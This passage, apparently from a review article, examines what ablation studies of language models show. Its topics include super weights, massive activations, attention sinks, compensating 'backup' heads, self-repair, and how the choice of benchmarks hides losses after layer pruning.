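An earlier version of the study, *Unveiling A Core Linguistic Region in Large Language Models* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), defined the region differently, as the weights that changed least, relative to their original values, during fine-tuning on the six languages. The researchers reasoned that a pre-trained model already has the rules common to all languages, so the weights encoding them should hardly need to change. Disrupting 1% of the smaller model's weights, chosen this way, raised its perplexity on Chinese text to about 71,000,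 compared with 6.8 when random weights were disrupted.

Two rules lead to the same collapse, which is reassuring, but the rules are not very independent. Both favour large weights, one because the same adjustment is a smaller fraction of a large weight, and the other because its importance score multiplies the gradient by the weight itself. The random controls matched the number of weights but not their size. Removing either region could therefore disable the model because both regions contain the same few exceptional weights.

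Zhang and colleagues found signs of this themselves in LLaMA-2-13B. For each token, the model passes a list of 5,120 numbers from layer to layer, and each place in the list is a channel. When they randomised the weights belonging to one channel throughout the model, randomising channel 2100 or 4743 did far more damage than randomising any other. The same change to two channels picked at random, 2800 and 4200, made almost no difference.

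Zhang and colleagues also disabled the model by changing a single weight. Before the running state enters a layer, a normalisation step rescales it and multiplies each channel by a learned weight. When they reset the weight for channel 2100 in the first layer to 1, its value before training, perplexity on Chinese text rose from 5.9 to about 83,000. The same reset for channel 2800 or 4200 had no noticeable effect.

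However, this experiment changed a weight rather than removing it. Multiplying the same weight by 4 gave a perplexity of 258, and multiplying it by 10 gave 4,363. If the damage grows steadily with the size of the weight, its trained value must be below 0.1, and the reset made the signal in that channel more than ten times too strong. An overly strong signal can make a network fail even if the network has lost no knowledge of language.

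Zhang and colleagues tested whether the two exceptional channels explained the full effect. They removed whole rows and columns with many high-scoring weights, first including the two channels and then leaving them in place. The table shows the larger model's perplexity, which is about 5.9 when nothing is removed.

| Rows or columns removed per matrix | Attention and MLP output | Same, two channels left in place | MLP only | Same, two channels left in place |
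|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,218 | 11.1 | 155 | 6.1 |
| 3 | 37,344 | 77.5 | 33,996 | 6.7 |
| 5 | 41,841 | 591 | 32,573 | 8.1 |

Nearly all the damage came from the two channels in the MLP matrices, but not in the attention matrices. Removing ten rows or columns from both kinds of matrix raised perplexity to about 514,000, even though the two channels' own weights were still there. The smaller model was more fragile, and removing three was enough to raise its perplexity to about 57,000. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the rest of the region is critical too, which is a fair claim about what the model needs. But a channel's values can change even when its own weights are kept, because other weights help produce those values, and the values turn out to matter a great deal.

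### Massive activations and attention sinks

Channels 2100 and 4743 also appear in a study that wasn't trying to locate language. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) found that many models have a handful of activations thousands of times larger than the rest. LLaMA-2-13B has exactly two, in those two channels and only at the first token of the text. They average about −1,278 and −788, while a typical activation is around 0.4 in size. Their values barely depend on the text's content, and the larger one varies by only about 1% between texts.

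These massive activations arise and take effect in several steps:

1. In the first few layers, all the numbers in the running state are of ordinary size. Then, within a single layer (the fourth in LLaMA-2-13B), the MLP adds an enormous number to a particular channel at the first token.
2. Later layers add to the running state instead of overwriting it, so the enormous number stays there until the last few layers.
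3. Each later layer normalises the running state before reading it. One or two huge numbers dominate the result, so the first token looks nearly the same to every later layer, whatever word it was.
4. Attention heads then give most of their attention to this token. Researchers call a token that receives so much attention regardless of its meaning an attention sink.

The last step depends on how attention works. A head gives each token $i$ a score $z_i$ and converts the scores into shares:

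$$a_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The attention shares always add up to 1, even when none of the earlier tokens is relevant. Suppose that 20 irrelevant tokens score −3 each and the first token scores 1. The first token then gets 73% of the attention, and the other 20 share 27%. If the first token loses its massive activation and its score drops to −3, every token gets about 5%, and the head passes on a mixture made up almost entirely of irrelevant tokens. With the sink in place, the head mostly adds the same fixed amount each time, which is why Sun and colleagues describe massive activations as biases, constants that the network adds to its calculations.

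Zeroing the two massive activations in LLaMA-2-13B just in the layer where they first appear raised perplexity on Wikipedia text from 4.88 to 5,729 and lowered average accuracy on five tests from 71.9% to 37.5%, about what guessing would give. Zeroing the same number of ordinary activations had no effect. Setting the massive activations to their average values left perplexity at 4.88 and accuracy at 71.9%. The model needs large values in those positions, but the values do not have to carry any information about the text.

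Sun and colleagues also trained models with explicit biases in the attention mechanism, and these models did not develop massive activations. Language models therefore need massive activations only if they have the usual design.

*A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) examined a wider range of models than earlier work and found that suppressing some massive activations causes no collapse. Researchers also disagree about how closely massive activations and attention sinks are related. *Anatomy of Massive Activations and Attention Sinks* (2026) reports that they occur together largely because of where most current models place the normalisation step, and that changing this placement decouples them. On its account, massive activations work like extra parameters for the whole model, while sinks bias individual heads towards nearby words. *Towards Understanding Massive Activations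 in Attention Sink Mechanism* (2026) also questions the view that massive activations are the main cause of sinks, and argues that both prevent the model from mixing tokens together too much. On all of these accounts, they regulate the model's computation.

### Super weights

The enormous number in the first step has to come from somewhere. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, traced it to single weights. The last matrix of an MLP computes its output for token $i$ and channel $j$ as a sum over neurons $k$:

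$$Y_{ij} = \sum_k X_{ik} W_{jk}$$

Many terms usually contribute to the sum, but if one neuron's value $X_{ik}$ and the weight $W_{jk}$ are both far larger than the others, their product accounts for almost all of it. This makes the weight easy to find from a single prompt. A spike in the matrix's input identifies the neuron, a spike in its output identifies the channel, and the weight that connects them is the candidate. In LLaMA-2-13B, the search led to a weight in the fourth layer that writes to channel 4743. Sun and colleagues saw the massive activations appear in the same layer, and channel 4743 is one of the two that stood out in the core language region.

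Yu and colleagues call a single weight whose removal disables the model a super weight. They found one to six in each model they list, always in an MLP's output matrix and usually in an early layer. Zeroing the only super weight in the original Llama-7B raised its perplexity on Wikipedia text from 5.67 to 1,211 and lowered its average accuracy on seven tests from 70.1% to 35.1%. When they kept the super weight and zeroed the 7,000 largest other weights, accuracy was still 69.2%.

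Without the super weight, the model gave far too much probability to very common tokens. "The" became about twice as likely, the full stop five times as likely and the comma ten times as likely. Given "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact model predicted "cold" with 81.4% probability, while the damaged model's top prediction was "the", at 9%.

The super weight matters partly because it creates the massive activation. When Yu and colleagues removed the super weight but restored that activation by hand, the model recovered about 42% of its lost accuracy, while perplexity remained at 721. The true recovery may be lower, since two of the seven repaired scores match the intact model's to the second decimal, which looks like a copying error. On the other five tests, the recovery is about 31%. The rest of the super weight's importance presumably comes from its effect at other tokens.

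Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, confirmed the collapse in five models using the positions that Yu and colleagues had published. In OLMo-1B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, zeroing two weights raised perplexity from 13.09 to 47,951. Accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of four-option school science questions, fell from 60.6% to 27.0%.

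In five other models, including Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B, the researchers zeroed the two largest weights in the MLP output matrices, with no measurable effect. They take this as evidence that super weights are not universal. The evidence is weak, because they searched these models by weight size rather than by activation spikes and so may have missed the super weights. The result does show that a weight's size is a bad guide to whether removing it will disable the model. The largest weights in Qwen2.5-1.5B, which were removed without harm, are bigger than those in OLMo-1B.

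An experiment on mixture-of-experts models provides a better test of universality. These models send each token through only a few of many separate MLPs, called experts. In a company blog post, *Language models are getting harder to kill*, Wesel (2025) used activation spikes to search four of these models for super weights. All four had candidates, but zeroing them stopped only Qwen3-MoE from writing coherent text. Its super weights were inside the same few experts that *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* had identified as critical. Some designs therefore seem to distribute computation widely enough that removing any single weight doesn't disable the model, though four models are a small sample.

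Subramanian and colleagues also tried fine-tuning OLMo-1B on ARC-Easy while changing only its largest weights, reasoning that the most important weights should be the most useful to train. Accuracy fell to about 25%, which is chance, whether they trained 100 weights or 8,192. Also training those weights' immediate neighbours didn't help. Training 4,096 randomly chosen weights in the same matrices raised accuracy from 60.7% to 64.2%, and a LoRA correction to those matrices raised it to 68.8%.

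They call all the weights in the failed runs super weights, but Yu and colleagues list only two in OLMo-1B, so nearly all of those weights were just large. The random-weight result also comes from a single run. More than a third of the large weights moved by over 10% during training, so gentler training might have done less harm. Still, the contrast between the large-weight and random-weight runs suggests that the rest of the network depends on the large weights staying near their present values, which makes them a poor choice for adjusting what the model knows.

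### A fuse or a store of language

The argument that language ability is located in parts whose removal disables the whole model depends on four premises: removing the part destroys the model's use of language, the removal takes away only what the part contributed, that contribution was specific to language, and an ability is located in any part it requires. Each premise has problems, some more serious than others.

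Removing super weights destroys less of a model's language ability than the rise in perplexity suggests. In OLMo-7B, zeroing two super weights raised perplexity from 9.6 to 42,024, yet the model still answered 60.5% of the ARC-Easy questions correctly, down from 73.3% (a retention of 0.83). Ranking four given answers is much easier than writing text, but the model could not have ranked them so well without extracting some information from the English questions. Wesel found the same pattern in Qwen3-MoE, which wrote nonsense without its super weights but still scored above chance on a multiple-choice test.

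Removing a part can also do damage beyond the loss of the information it contributed. Setting the massive activations to zero disables the model, but setting them to their average values does no harm, so the damage comes from putting the later layers into a state they cannot handle.

The contribution also isn't specific to language. Everything a language model does comes out as text, so any general breakdown will look like a loss of language. Zhang and colleagues measured the core region's effect by perplexity in 30 languages, and a breakdown of the whole computation would raise perplexity in all of them. Sun and colleagues found that massive activations also act as fixed biases in image models, so they are unlikely to be a store of grammar.

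The last premise would be false even if the others were true. Removing a radio's fuse stops the music on every station, but the fuse doesn't contain the music, and a short piece of wire in its place brings every station back. Likewise, replacing the massive activations with one constant, the same for every text, restores the model completely.

The comparison works less well for the super weights. Researchers can't replace a weight with its average over many texts, because a weight is the same for every text. The nearest equivalent is restoring the massive activation, which repaired less than half of the damage. The core language region is even harder to judge. It contains some fuses, but a region of 200 million weights very probably also contains a good deal of knowledge about language. Zeroing the whole region can't separate the effects of the two, because removing the fuses alone would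 be enough to cause the collapse.

Zhang and colleagues come closer to finding parts that carry an ability in their work on individual languages. For each of six languages, they took the top 1% of weights and discarded any that were also in the top or bottom 1% for another of the six. Much as in the coding study by Kum and colleagues, this excludes weights that the model needs for any text. Removing the Russian weights from LLaMA-2-7B raised perplexity from 12.1 to 41.4 on Russian and from 9.4 to 22.6 on the closely related Ukrainian. Perplexity rose by less than 10% in the nine other languages tested, whereas removing weights that the whole model depends on would have disabled every language. Removing the Arabic weights raised perplexity from 6.8 to 135 on Arabic and from 6.5 to 43 on Persian, which uses a version of the same script.

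They also report that removing the Arabic weights lowered accuracy on an Arabic exam from 25.6% to 1.5%, but this is weaker evidence. The questions had four or five options, so the intact model did little better than guessing. Removing the weights also made the model favour option A much more strongly, and the scoring had excluded every question whose right answer was A.

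## Why removing one part at a time can mislead

Removing a super weight or a massive activation does more damage than the loss of its own contribution can explain. A single ablation can also understate a part's importance. The model may score as well as before because a second part does the same work or because later parts adjust. Occasionally the score rises because the removed part was interfering with that particular task.

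### Two parts, either of which is enough

Three hypothetical small models each score 80 on arithmetic using two attention heads, A and B. In the first, either head alone is enough to score 80. In the second, B finishes a calculation that A begins, so the model needs both. In the third, each head independently contributes half the score. The table gives the scores after each removal; all the numbers are invented.

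| Heads removed | Either is enough | Model needs both | Each adds half |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| A | 80 | 0 | 40 |
| B | 80 | 0 | 40 |
| A and B | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When either head is enough, an experimenter who ablates them one at a time sees no loss and may conclude that both are dispensable. Deleting both then destroys arithmetic. To catch the mistake, the experimenter has to compare the joint damage with the separate damages. Write $d_A$ and $d_B$ for the points lost when each head is gone, and $d_{AB}$ for the points lost when both are. The interaction is

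$$I_{AB} = d_{AB} - d_A - d_B$$

The interaction is 80 if either head is enough, −80 if the model needs both, and 0 if each adds half. A positive interaction indicates redundancy, and single ablations can't reveal it because they don't measure $d_{AB}$, the drop from removing both heads. The blocks of the MambaVision image classifiers behave somewhat like this, since they mattered far more when removed together than one at a time.

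Whole capabilities could be redundant in the same way. A model might be able to answer questions about French history using what it learned from either French or English text. Knowledge of each language would then count as optional for history, but removing both would leave the model unable to answer. So a developer can't assume it is safe to delete several capabilities together just because each one is optional.

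### Too many combinations to test

Testing every combination of parts would avoid this problem, but the number of combinations doubles with each added part. Twenty parts have 1,048,576 subsets, which would take twelve days to test at one second each. The 1,024 attention heads of Llama-3.1-8B form 523,776 pairs and about 178 million triples, and the total number of subsets has 309 digits. Researchers therefore test a small selection of combinations.

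In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) tried several ways of selecting. They studied how GPT-2-small picks the right name to finish sentences like the one about Mary, John and the apple, and traced the ability to a circuit of 26 attention heads. They measured performance by the difference between the logits of the right and wrong names. A logit is the raw score a model gives a token before converting the scores into probabilities. On average, the right name's logit was 3.56 higher than the wrong name's, which makes the right name about 35 times as probable.

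To find out whether the circuit was complete, they removed the same set of heads $K$ from the circuit $C$ and from the whole model $M$, and compared the performance $F$ of what remained:

$$\text{gap}(K) = \left|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)\right|$$

In the example where either head is enough, a circuit with only head A does arithmetic as well as the whole model, so it looks complete. But when A is removed from both, the circuit scores 0 and the model still scores 80, so the circuit has left something out.

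The 26 heads have about 67 million subsets. When Wang and colleagues removed heads at random, or one functional class at a time, the gaps between circuit and model were small and the circuit seemed complete. They then tried a greedy search, adding one head at a time to $K$ to widen the gap. They found sets with gaps of up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference, so the circuit is a very poor guide to the model after some removals. Most of these sets mixed heads from several classes in no obvious pattern, which explains why removing one class at a time had missed them.

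Greedy searches also have blind spots. When either A or B is enough, removing just one does no damage, so a search that looks for damage by starting with the most damaging single part has no basis for picking either.

Probabilistic methods combine the results of many joint ablations. An ordinary ablation measures how likely a correct answer is when certain units are missing. Nam, Campbell and colleagues, in *Understanding Task Representations in Neural Networks via Bayesian Ablation*, turn this around and calculate which units were probably present, given a correct answer. A mask $m$ records which units the experimenter kept and which went to zero. If the network's accuracy with that mask is $p_m$, and all masks are equally likely beforehand, the probability of the mask given success is

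$$P(m \mid \text{correct}) = \frac{p_m/(1-p_m)}{\sum_{m'} p_{m'}/(1-p_{m'})}$$

They use the odds $p_m/(1-p_m)$ instead of the accuracy because odds separate good masks from bad ones more sharply. The probabilities of all the masks that keep a given unit add up to near 1 if the task needs the unit, near 0 if the unit interferes with the task, and near 0.5 if it makes no difference.

Suppose that accuracy is 0.95 as long as head A or head B is present and 0.05 when both are gone. Three of the four masks then have odds of 19, and the fourth has odds of about 0.05. The probability that A was present is $38/57.05$, or 0.67, so the method detects that A matters, which a single ablation could not do. The probability that both heads were missing is a clearer sign. It is only 0.001, but would be about 0.11 (0.33 × 0.33) if the two were independent.

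Nam and colleagues applied the method to a small network that had learned facts about 350 animals. A layer of 24 units sets the network's task, which is to report one of 36 kinds of feature, such as the animal's category. Knowing whether a single unit was present reduced the uncertainty about which task the network had succeeded at by about 4%, while knowing the whole mask, meaning which of the 24 units were present, reduced it by about 83%. The tasks are therefore spread over many units. Redundancy is not the main reason, because dependencies between units accounted for less than 5% of the variety in the masks, so most units contributed fairly independently. Nam and colleagues chose this network because its task layer is explicit and well understood, and they acknowledge that this limits how far the results generalise. There are 16.8 million possible masks for 24 units, and a language model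 has far more units.

### Backup heads and the Hydra effect

The best-known case of compensation in a language model comes from the same work on GPT-2-small. Three of the circuit's heads, the name movers, attend to the right name and copy it into the prediction. Wang and colleagues expected the model to fail when they ablated all three at once, but the logit difference fell by only 5% because other heads were now supplying the name. The researchers called the eight most influential of these heads backup name movers. In the intact model, four of the eight closely resembled the name movers and the other four behaved differently, with two copying both names equally.

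This compensation happens immediately and without changing the weights, unlike recovery through further training. Wang and colleagues guessed that it came from dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network so that it learns not to rely on any one of them. But Chinchilla 7B, a Google DeepMind language model trained without dropout, also compensated in *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023), so dropout can't be the general explanation.

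McGrath and colleagues gave Chinchilla 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about the sport that Honus Wagner played. They replaced the output of one attention layer at a time with its output on other prompts. In one example, when they did this to layer 18, layer 20 did much more to raise the logit of the right answer. They call this compensation the Hydra effect, after the mythical monster that grew new heads when one was cut off.

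To measure compensation, researchers compare two effects of the same ablation. The direct effect is the change in the answer's logit when the component's output changes but every later component keeps its original output. The total effect is the change when the later components are free to respond. Let $Y(a, m)$ be the logit when the component outputs $a$ and the later components output $m$. If $a$ is the normal output, $a'$ the replacement, and $m(a)$ whatever the later components output in response to $a$, then

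$$\text{direct} = Y(a', m(a)) - Y(a, m(a))$$

$$\text{total} = Y(a', m(a')) - Y(a, m(a))$$

Compensation is the total effect minus the direct effect. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, give the example of a head that adds 0.5 to the right token's logit. If removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the direct effect is −0.5 and the total effect is −0.2, so later parts have made up 0.3, or 60% of the loss. An ordinary ablation test measures only the total effect, so it would miss that 0.3.

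Compensation was strongest in the middle layers of Chinchilla, where it restored about 70% of the lost logit. At layer 23 of 32, the size of the direct effect accounted for 92% of the variation in compensation. Later attention layers compensated by adding more to the answer's logit, and late MLP layers, which normally reduce the logit of the leading answer, compensated by reducing it less. Attention contributed more than the MLPs after ablations in early layers, but by layer 23 nearly all of the compensation came from the MLPs.

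The two sources have different implications for how much a part matters. Suppose a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7. The head's net contribution is 0.3, and removing the head lowers the logit by 0.3, so the ablation fairly measures what the model got from the head. Now suppose the head adds 1 and a backup adds 0.7 only when the head is removed. The ablation again lowers the logit by 0.3, but this time it misses most of what the head normally contributes.

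### How much later parts make up

Rushing and Nanda looked for compensation outside these special tasks by ablating individual heads while models from several families processed ordinary text. They found it for many heads in the later layers, but it was rarely complete and varied greatly. When the same head was removed, later parts might compensate for almost none of the loss on one token and more than all of it on the next, so that the correct token's logit rose. For some heads with a large direct effect, the size of that effect had no clear relationship to the damage from removing them.

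Some of the compensation comes from a part of the network that merely rescales numbers. Before the model computes its final logits, it divides the running state by a factor $S$ proportional to the state's overall size. Removing a head usually makes the state smaller, so the new factor $S'$ is smaller too, and dividing by it enlarges everything that remains. If nothing else responds,

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'} \times \text{direct effect}$$

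If a token has a logit of 15, removing a head has a direct effect of −0.5, and $S$ is 2% larger than $S'$, then the first term adds 0.30 and the second subtracts 0.51, so the logit falls by only 0.21. Rescaling has offset more than half of the loss, even though no other component has taken over the head's function. Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though they regard this as a rough indication. They recommend either avoiding zero ablation, which changes the size of the running state the most, or holding the scaling factor fixed.

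A few neurons contributed much of the rest of the repair. In Llama-7B, after one late head was ablated, a single neuron out of the layer's 11,008 often made up for 10% or more of the head's direct effect. Often these neurons had been suppressing the correct token and suppressed it less after the ablation. The neurons involved also changed from prompt to prompt. In the small model Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten that contributed most to the repair on more than 16% of the tokens examined.

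*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) later confirmed the backup heads by joint ablation. Removing the three name movers from GPT-2-small lowered the logit difference only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of the eight backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Holding the backups to their original outputs lowered the logit difference by a further 0.57. Removing the name movers and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

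They also prove that no score computed for a component in the intact model can always detect a backup. A perfectly dormant backup and a useless component can have the same activation and gradient, and removing either one alone has no effect. Their method measures how much damage removing each candidate does, before and after the name movers are removed, and ranks the candidates by the increase. For the 141 other heads in GPT-2-small, this takes only 284 evaluations. Given a randomly chosen known backup and a randomly chosen other head, the method ranks the backup higher 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best score based on the intact model alone.

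The method works only if the experimenter already knows which parts to remove first. It found the backups only after the right three heads were removed. Removing other sets of three heads that did similar damage lowered the figure to about 40%, worse than chance. Evidence from other circuits is also weaker. The ranking agreed with an independent measure of compensation in 11 of 12 tests, but the average correlation was only 0.12.

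Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, question whether another part really takes over when one is removed. They studied four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters that had to judge statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried just over half of the preference for the right verdict. The researchers gradually moved this signal from its normal value to its value for a matching statement with the opposite answer, rather than only removing it. The contribution of a backup that switches on when the signal fails should stay flat and then rise, while that of a part that constantly works against the signal should change in a straight line.

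Ahmad and colleagues found that most of the parts they tested fitted a straight line, though they accept that other smooth curves might fit as well. Of 81 neurons and similar units downstream, 68 responded reliably, and 52 of those moved in the opposite direction to the signal. They call these 52 units counterweights and conclude that ablation releases opposition that was already there. Rescaling explained at most 4.5% of the response in this setting. The proportion of counterweights may be unusual, because they tested only one task, read from a single token, and selected units that promote or suppress words related to truth.

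In GPT-2-small, seven of the ten heads that their intervention could reach also behaved as counterweights. Gong and colleagues' measurements are compatible with this, since the backup heads already contributed 0.57 before any removal and contributed more as more name movers were removed. "Backup" is therefore probably a misleading name, at least for this group, because these heads were never switched off. Whichever account is right, the effect of removing one part still depends on how the others respond.

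Rushing and Nanda argue that compensation does limited harm to the search for circuits. A few components matter far more than the rest and stand out even after later components have made up for much of their loss. Borderline components are more likely to end up in the wrong group.

Compensation can also make a part look unnecessary when the intact model uses it heavily, which complicates the advice to trust findings that something is optional more than findings that it is load-bearing. If ablating one part doesn't hurt a model's performance, the model can do without that part as long as everything else stays in place. The result doesn't show that the part would still be optional if other parts were removed too, or that the intact model doesn't use it.

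### When removal improves a score

GPT-2-small also contains two heads that lower the right name's score. When Wang and colleagues blocked these heads' direct influence on the output, the logit difference grew. They speculate that the heads make the model less confident, which raises its loss slightly when its guess is right and lowers it more when the guess is wrong. If so, the heads would hurt performance on sentences about Mary and John but help the model overall.

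Nguyen, Bair and Kolter (2026), in *Can Capability Enhancement Be Localized?*, searched for heads whose removal helps. They used three open models of about 3 billion parameters and four tests: arithmetic, programming, commonsense and yes/no questions. For each combination of model and test, they zeroed each head separately on a set of practice questions and kept the ten most promising. They then tried all the pairs and triples among those ten. For a model with 576 heads, this takes 741 trials, while trying every set of up to three heads would take about 32 million. Finally, they zeroed the best set and tested the model on new questions.

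The largest gain was in SmolLM3, where removing at most three heads raised arithmetic accuracy from 70.4% to 83.5%, with no further training. All 12 combinations of model and test improved, but nine of the gains were under three percentage points. SmolLM3's gain in programming, from 50.4% to 52.0%, amounts to eight more correct answers out of 500 and could easily be chance. The arithmetic gain is much too large to be chance, and it can't just be overfitting to the test questions, because they weren't used to choose the heads.

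Nguyen and colleagues don't claim that every model has such heads for every task, and they don't know whether a different sample of practice questions would lead to the same heads. Their search could also miss heads that help only in combination, because it discards any head that does poorly alone. The experiments don't show what the removed heads were computing.

They do offer a possible explanation, which they prove for a very simple attention model with three heads. The model learns two tasks with a shared input feature. Task A requires ignoring the feature, and task B requires multiplying it by some number, say 2. The model can't distinguish the two tasks, so it learns to multiply the feature by 1, which leaves an average squared error of 1 on each task. Training also tends to concentrate each feature in a single head, chosen by the random starting weights. With probability 4/9, the head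 that carries the shared feature carries neither of the other two features the tasks need.

Deleting that head then reduces the error on task A from 1 to 0 and raises the error on task B from 1 to 4. The model had already reached the best possible compromise between the tasks, so the deletion could improve A only by making B worse.

The proof doesn't show that anything similar happens in SmolLM3, and whether it does is unknown. Each reported gain was measured only on the task used to choose which heads to remove. A head whose removal improves arithmetic may be useless, or another ability may depend on it, and testing only arithmetic won't reveal which.

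## How the choice of tests decides what counts as loss of function

A claim that a model has lost no function covers only the tests that somebody ran. In 2024, for example, researchers reported, based on test scores, that some language models could lose a quarter or even half of their layers with little effect. Others have since removed layers in much the same way, run different tests, and found that some models could no longer do simple sums.

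Layer removal, also called layer pruning or depth pruning, is popular because it is simple. Deleting a layer saves the memory and computation it used, and the remaining model runs on ordinary software.

### How researchers choose the layers

Write $f_i(x_i)$ for the contribution that layer $i$ adds to the running state $x_i$:

$$x_{i+1} = x_i + f_i(x_i)$$

If the contribution is small, the next layer receives nearly the same input whether or not layer $i$ is there. Men, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *ShortGPT*, turned this idea into a score called Block Influence, a block being another name for a layer:

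$$\text{BI}_i = 1 - \mathbb{E}_{t}\left[\frac{x_{i,t} \cdot x_{i+1,t}}{\lVert x_{i,t}\rVert\,\lVert x_{i+1,t}\rVert}\right]$$

The fraction is the cosine similarity between the layer's input and its output at token $t$. It is 1 if the two point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. The researcher runs the model on sample text, averages over the tokens, and deletes the layers with the lowest Block Influence. According to *FoldGPT* (2024), most middle layers have a cosine similarity above 0.9, so their Block Influence is below 0.1.

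A layer can change the running state considerably and still leave a similarity of 0.9. If the layer's contribution is at right angles to the running state and $r$ times as long, the similarity is $1/\sqrt{1+r^2}$. This equals 0.9 when $r = 0.48$, so the contribution is almost half as long as the running state.

Deep layers also tend to score low on Block Influence for a reason unrelated to their usefulness. Block Influence measures only how far a layer turns the running state. That state gets longer as layers add to it, while each layer's contribution stays about the same size, so later layers turn it less. A small turn may still determine which digit the model writes next.

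The ranking can also depend on the sample text. In *When Fewer Layers Break More Chains*, Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2025) computed Block Influence for Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba. The three lowest-scoring layers were 20, 17 and 21 on text from books, but 2, 3 and 1 on competition mathematics problems. For Llama-3.1-8B, the ranking hardly changed.

### The early claim and its tests

Men and colleagues removed 27% of Llama-2-7B this way. Its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, fell only from 45.4 to 44.0, while its average over 13 tests fell by 14%.

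That average hid a near-total loss on XSum, which asks for a one-sentence summary of a news article. Pruning cut the XSum score from 19.4 to 0.67. Because XSum was one of thirteen tests and its score was low to begin with, this took only 1.4 points off an average of 47.8. Two other tests could hardly have shown a loss, because the intact model already scored at about chance. It scored 33.0 on a test with three options and 50.0 on a test with two, and the pruned model scored 33.0 and 52.5.

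In *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024) deleted runs of consecutive layers, then repaired the model with a little further training ("healing"). The Llama-2 models kept most of their MMLU score until 45% to 55% of their layers were gone, then dropped suddenly to 25%, the score expected from guessing. The drop came at about 35% of layers removed for Mistral 7B and about 20% for the Qwen models.

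Both studies also measured how well the pruned models predicted text, and together their results show that a model can do well on this measure and badly on MMLU, or the reverse. When Men and colleagues removed 27% of a quantized Llama-2-7B, its perplexity rose from 8.0 to 40.8 while its MMLU score stayed at 43. Removing super weights can separate the two measures in the same way. By contrast, after healing on at least 164 million tokens of web text, the loss of Gromov and colleagues' pruned models rose only slowly and steadily, even past the point where MMLU fell to chance.

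Both groups reported losses on other tasks. Men and colleagues acknowledged that removing layers harms generation more than multiple choice. Gromov and colleagues reported that any amount of pruning lowered GSM8K and HellaSwag scores. They suggested that early layers store knowledge while deeper ones do computations such as mathematical reasoning, which is a much narrower claim than that the deep layers are dispensable.

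### Why the three kinds of test disagree

Perplexity, multiple choice and free generation test different abilities. When researchers measure perplexity, the model predicts each token from the correct text before it, so a bad prediction has no effect on the next one. Perplexity is also averaged over many easy tokens, so a failure limited to the digits of a calculation barely changes it.

On most multiple-choice tests, the model only has to give the right option a higher probability than the wrong ones. It can do this even when its probabilities are badly distorted, so its MMLU score can stay level while its perplexity rises fivefold.

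In free generation, the model's own output becomes its next input. Suppose a solution takes 20 steps and one wrong step spoils it. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes 82% of its solutions correctly ($0.99^{20}$), while one that gets each step right 95% of the time finishes 36%. Men and colleagues suggested that generation performance drops most because errors accumulate in this way. But a generation score can also fall because the model repeats itself or uses the wrong format, so a low score doesn't show what the model has lost.

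### What later tests found

Reasoning models write out long solutions before they answer, and usually do better when they can write more. Wang, Lyu and colleagues tested two such models on problems that included the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination. Qwen3-8B solved about 45% of the exam's 30 problems with one of its 36 layers removed and about 15% with two removed, averaged over three ways of choosing the layers. Its MMLU score fell only gradually as more layers were removed. According to the paper's introduction, performance on this exam collapses after the loss of one layer, but in the detailed results it collapses after the loss of two or three.

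The pruned models often got stuck repeating themselves. Removing one layer chosen by Block Influence raised the share of Qwen3-8B's answers that repeated the same long string at least ten times from 0.1 to 0.4, and removing two raised it to 1.0. Fine-tuning on worked solutions almost eliminated the repetition but did not fully restore the reasoning scores, so a test that measured only repetition would have missed the remaining loss. On one problem, a 7-billion-parameter model missing one layer correctly found that the answer depended on the prime number 17, then repeated a sentence about 17 until it ran out of space. After fine-tuning, it wrote a tidy solution based on 11 and answered 5, but the correct answer was 110.

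Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning in Large Language Models*, distinguished damage to a model's text from damage to its calculation. Removing layer 24 from Mistral-7B made it ramble after giving a valid answer, but its scores didn't drop. Removing certain layers from Llama-3.1-8B or Qwen2.5-7B ruined their mathematics and coding, though their text stayed mostly fluent. One pruned model set out a word problem correctly but then miscalculated 32 × 6 as 364.

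Another test used sums such as (7 + 5) − 6, where the answer is one digit and the model only has to rank that digit first. Removing a single layer near the middle of Llama-3.1-8B caused a large drop in accuracy. The model didn't have to write out any working, so errors accumulating from step to step can't fully explain its poor mathematics.

Retraining restored performance on some tests far more than on others. After losing a quarter of its layers and training on answers written by the intact model, Llama-3.1-8B kept about 90% of its multiple-choice performance but only 63% of its generation performance. In an experiment more favourable to recovery, Shrestha and colleagues retrained all the weights on the GSM8K training problems. The pruned Llama's GSM8K score rose from 0.9% to 51.5%, still far below the original 79.3%. Mistral reached only 11.3%, compared with 46.1% originally.

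More training might close the gap, but results from one public model suggest that it would take a great deal. Minitron, a version of Llama-3.1-8B with half of its layers removed, was trained on about 94 billion more tokens. Shrestha and colleagues report that accuracy on the one-digit sums fell from 58% to 13% after pruning, when guessing a digit would give 10%, and that the extra training did not restore it. They treat this as only suggestive, because Minitron's developers chose the layers and the training data differently and reported better results after additional stages of training.

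### Six capabilities in four small models

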